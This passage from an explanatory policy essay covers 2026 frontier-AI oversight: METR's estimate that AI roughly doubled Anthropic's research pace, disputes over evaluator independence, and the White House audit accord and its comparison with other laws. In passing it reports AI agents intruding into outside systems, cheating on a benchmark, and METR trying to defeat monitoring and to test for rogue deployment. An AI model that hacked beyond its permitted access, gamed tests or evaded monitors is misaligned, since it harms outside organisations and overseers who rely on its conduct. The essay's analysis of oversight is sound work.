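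A company can describe its own models' behaviour too generously. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic told Congress in writing its models' intrusions into other organisations were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from this claim.

### How far AI speeds up research at Anthropic

METR next investigated the research threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can meet this threshold by making two years' progress in one year. Anthropic had stated in August that it was below the threshold. From mid-August to late October, METR examined internal data on training, algorithms, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff members. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

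The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models have improved on this index since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including the latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 in a recent Anthropic system card, according to the newsletter writer thezvi, who quotes METR's report at length.

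METR judged, partly from evidence it could not publish, that the rate of progress had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. This applies only to well-specified tasks, which a computer or a clear set of rules can score. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. On the 1.9 estimate, AI would then account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and progress without its help would be about 1.18 times the old rate.

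In informal polls, Anthropic staff using the best internal model reported much larger effects, saying on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If that were literally true, a mere doubling of progress would be surprising. Staff may overestimate their own gains, or produce far more code and experiments without getting proportionately better models. METR found that AI mostly helped human researchers and did not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

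The philosopher Toby Ord objected that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If the trend line allows for that jump, progress has been only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR's conclusion did not rest mainly on the test scores, which were the part of the evidence that Anthropic had left in. Rodriguez also mentions that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

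Shlegeris may be right, but outsiders can't check. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR said this left the public relying on METR's judgement more than it considered ideal. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give rivals "a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a good reason to keep the details from competitors, but not from a government body that could read them in confidence. thezvi supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

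Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold "has already been crossed". METR's best guess matched the doubling in speed that the policy requires, its 80% figure supported the link to automated research, and it had found no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration within a year. However, the interval around the 1.9 estimate extends well below 2, and METR was not confident about the bottlenecks because its view of them had changed several times. The wording also gave Anthropic some leeway. Its August report had put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", and METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers.

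Five days after METR's report, Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. The timing suggests METR's study contributed, and Anthropic's stated reasons are close to what METR measured. But Anthropic already had the underlying data, and McCandlish had said on the day of METR's report that the company would soon publish its own assessment against the policy. A company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose important facts. METR may therefore have affected when and how openly Anthropic reached its conclusion more than the conclusion itself.

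### Whether the evaluators are independent

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Officials were also suspicious of the many evaluators with ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to calculate how to do the most good. Its supporters generally want to slow AI development because they fear it could lead to human extinction.

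Other critics think the evaluators are too close to the companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. People in the field add that it has always been small, and that former employees of AI companies are well suited to evaluating models.

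An evaluator committed to slowing AI down would exaggerate the danger, while one with friends at the companies would play it down. METR's findings don't fit either pattern very well. In May, it concluded that agents could not sustain a large rogue deployment, and in November it found more acceleration than its own team had expected. It is also unclear which finding would please Anthropic, since news that its models were improving twice as fast could both worry regulators and attract investors.

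METR's reply about funding answers only part of the objection. METR used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits in the Hugging Face investigation. Access matters more than the credits, because METR could not have done any of these investigations without an invitation. A strict rule against personal ties would not remove this dependence on invitations, and it would exclude some of the people who understand the systems best.

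The charge of pseudoscience is hardest to answer when the evidence is secret. Anyone can reanalyse the data behind METR's time-horizon chart, and several critics have found weaknesses in it, but only METR and Anthropic can check the estimate that AI caused 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic chose to keep that evidence secret, but the secrecy also damages METR's reputation.

The suggested alternatives also have problems. The contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for clients, and Eric Syphard, its head of AI, told Curi that many existing evaluations focus on performance and neglect questions like how often models create software vulnerabilities. But a contractor whose clients pay for evaluations has a financial tie that METR avoids. A former Trump adviser wanted the programmer John Carmack to do the evaluations. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review one another's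 models, which seems unlikely given how fiercely they compete.

### What the accord of 29 September commits companies to

On 29 September, nearly two dozen technology executives had lunch with Trump at the White House. Six companies signed a short document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump had ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to Infosecurity Magazine, the signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon have both published safety frameworks, but neither is on the list.

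The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company should have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways";
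- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company acts on them.

Under the accord, the outside auditor checks the company's controls, which is different from testing the model. An auditor could confirm that a company monitors its models for biological risk without judging whether a model is dangerous. METR did both in its May investigation by testing the models and trying to defeat the monitoring.

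National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord sets no technical standards for auditors to apply, names no auditors, puts no agency in charge and includes no penalties. It compares the arrangement to auditing in finance and healthcare, where companies also have internal controls, independent checks and board oversight. Unlike AI auditors under the accord, however, financial auditors work from detailed accounting rules and can face legal consequences for a bad audit.

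Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he also said the companies would be "policing each other". Zuckerberg told reporters that the leaders had drafted the principles, which helps explain why so much of the document describes what their companies already did or had promised to do. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had already committed to having independent evaluators.

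The companies had made a similar agreement with the Biden administration, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which began with a promise to test models internally and externally before release. Those commitments applied only to models more powerful than any on the market at the time, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation covered the same issues. The 2026 accord covers any frontier model that a company trains and deploys, and adds the board committee and the internal team. Its signatories likewise accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps", but do not promise to support a law that does so.

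The accord is stronger than California's law on outside checks but weaker on almost everything else.

| | White House accord | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Expected of every signatory | Optional | Required, with two exceptions |
| Capability thresholds | None | Company sets its own | Company sets its own |
| Rule for withholding a model | None | None | Yes, by the company's own criteria |
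| Board or management oversight | Independent board committee | Company describes its governance | Company states who is responsible |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of turnover, under the AI Act |

The accord thus revives, in voluntary form, the independent audits that California's legislators removed from SB 53 a year earlier. It does not include capability thresholds, which most companies' own frameworks contain, and none of its four layers includes a promise to publish what the auditors find. The auditors' reports go to the board committee, and the public might learn even less from them than from METR's redacted reports.

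On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they plan to put the internal controls in place. They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for a board committee to review compliance by the same date. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these dates, but the auditors are due a month before the standards, and each company will apparently write the standards that its own auditor applies.

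### Who would test models and who could stop a release

Under the accord, a company picks its own auditor and can release a model whatever the auditor finds. The administration prefers this arrangement. A White House official told Curi that if the companies considered the situation so dire, they had "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models". Under the June executive order, federal agencies can test a model before release only if the developer agrees, and neither the order nor the accord gives anyone outside the company a new power to stop the release.

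Henry Papadatos, who runs SaferAI, welcomed companies' voluntary efforts that September but objected that these were "only based on their goodwill". The accord has the same weakness. If an evaluator finds something serious and the company disagrees, the evaluator can complain privately to the board committee or resign. It may be unable to explain its objection publicly if its contract lets the company redact the evidence.

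Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have worked on a federal alternative. Their first draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dates from early June 2026 and has one part on CAISI and another on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. By 22 July it had been succeeded by the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. The act's stated purpose is federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier models. This is wider than the accord, which leaves oversight to company boards, and wider than state laws that depend mainly on disclosure. Trahan wants a civilian agency to oversee the models, whereas the executive order gives a role to the NSA.

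Anthropic drafted its own variation on the FRONTIER Act, and the draft leaked in October. Nathan Calvin, a critic whose objections thezvi lists, thought the draft would make it very hard for the executive branch to block a company's model. Companies that accept outside evaluation may still resist giving outsiders the power to act on the results.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the two powers separate. An evaluator that could block a release would face far more pressure from companies, which would have good reason to withhold information from it. METR obtained an unusual amount of access partly because its findings had no automatic consequences. An evaluator could report to a regulator with the power to act, as an accident investigator does in aviation. The regulator could then require companies to cooperate, so that access no longer depended on their goodwill. This would also answer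 the complaint about METR's relationships better than any promise about funding. This arrangement would not help much if the regulator lacked the staff to understand the reports, which is a real risk for a body as small as the EU's AI Office.

### The effect of tests and the effect of incidents

The idea of outside evaluation was well established before the summer's incidents. The EU's Code required it in 2025, and METR recommended regular outside assessments across the industry in May 2026. The first Obernolte-Trahan draft, which included a section on independent verification, dates from 2 June, more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so the incidents did not give rise to the proposal. METR's report preceded the draft by two weeks, but no public document links the two, and legislators had older models, including the audits that California had rejected.

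Incidents better explain why the White House changed its mind. Trump had called fears of catastrophe "a hoax", and his officials had treated evaluators' ties to effective altruism as nearly disqualifying. Then OpenAI's agents carried out break-ins over the summer, and former employees of AI companies publicly warned of an existential threat. Elections were due in November, and Eastland cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI.

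The incidents seem to have influenced the wording of the accord as well. As Infosecurity Magazine observes, the clause about models that hack or access systems in unintended ways describes what had just happened at three of the companies that signed. The June executive order, written before those disclosures, dealt with models' hacking ability but not with models that attack outsiders during a test. The references to biosecurity and chemical threats probably come from the companies' frameworks, which had covered those dangers since 2023.

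Company leaders also helped make outside evaluation acceptable. On 12 September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading companies and named METR as a suitable one, and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported giving independent evaluators access like that of employees. Trump's accord came 17 days later. Since the signatories drafted the principles themselves, their support explains the audit clause more directly than anything METR had published. But the companies had learned from METR's earlier work that they could let evaluators in without losing control of their secrets.

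Tests and incidents sometimes overlap. The Hugging Face attack happened while the agents were taking a benchmark, and METR and Redwood's investigation of it produced evidence about how agents cooperate and why they cheat. Without that investigation, the public would have known about the break-in but would have had only OpenAI's explanation of it. The investigation was published a month before the accord, so officials could have used it, but none of those quoted at the signing gave it as a reason.

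METR's findings had a clearer effect on people who already followed the subject. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the campaign newsletter secureainow, used the May report to argue that Congress should make outside evaluation mandatory. The November study changed the minds of some specialists. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. After the study, he said he had been seriously wrong. The milestones the White House announced in December, four weeks after the study, cover auditors, boards and controls but do not limit how fast companies may automate their research.
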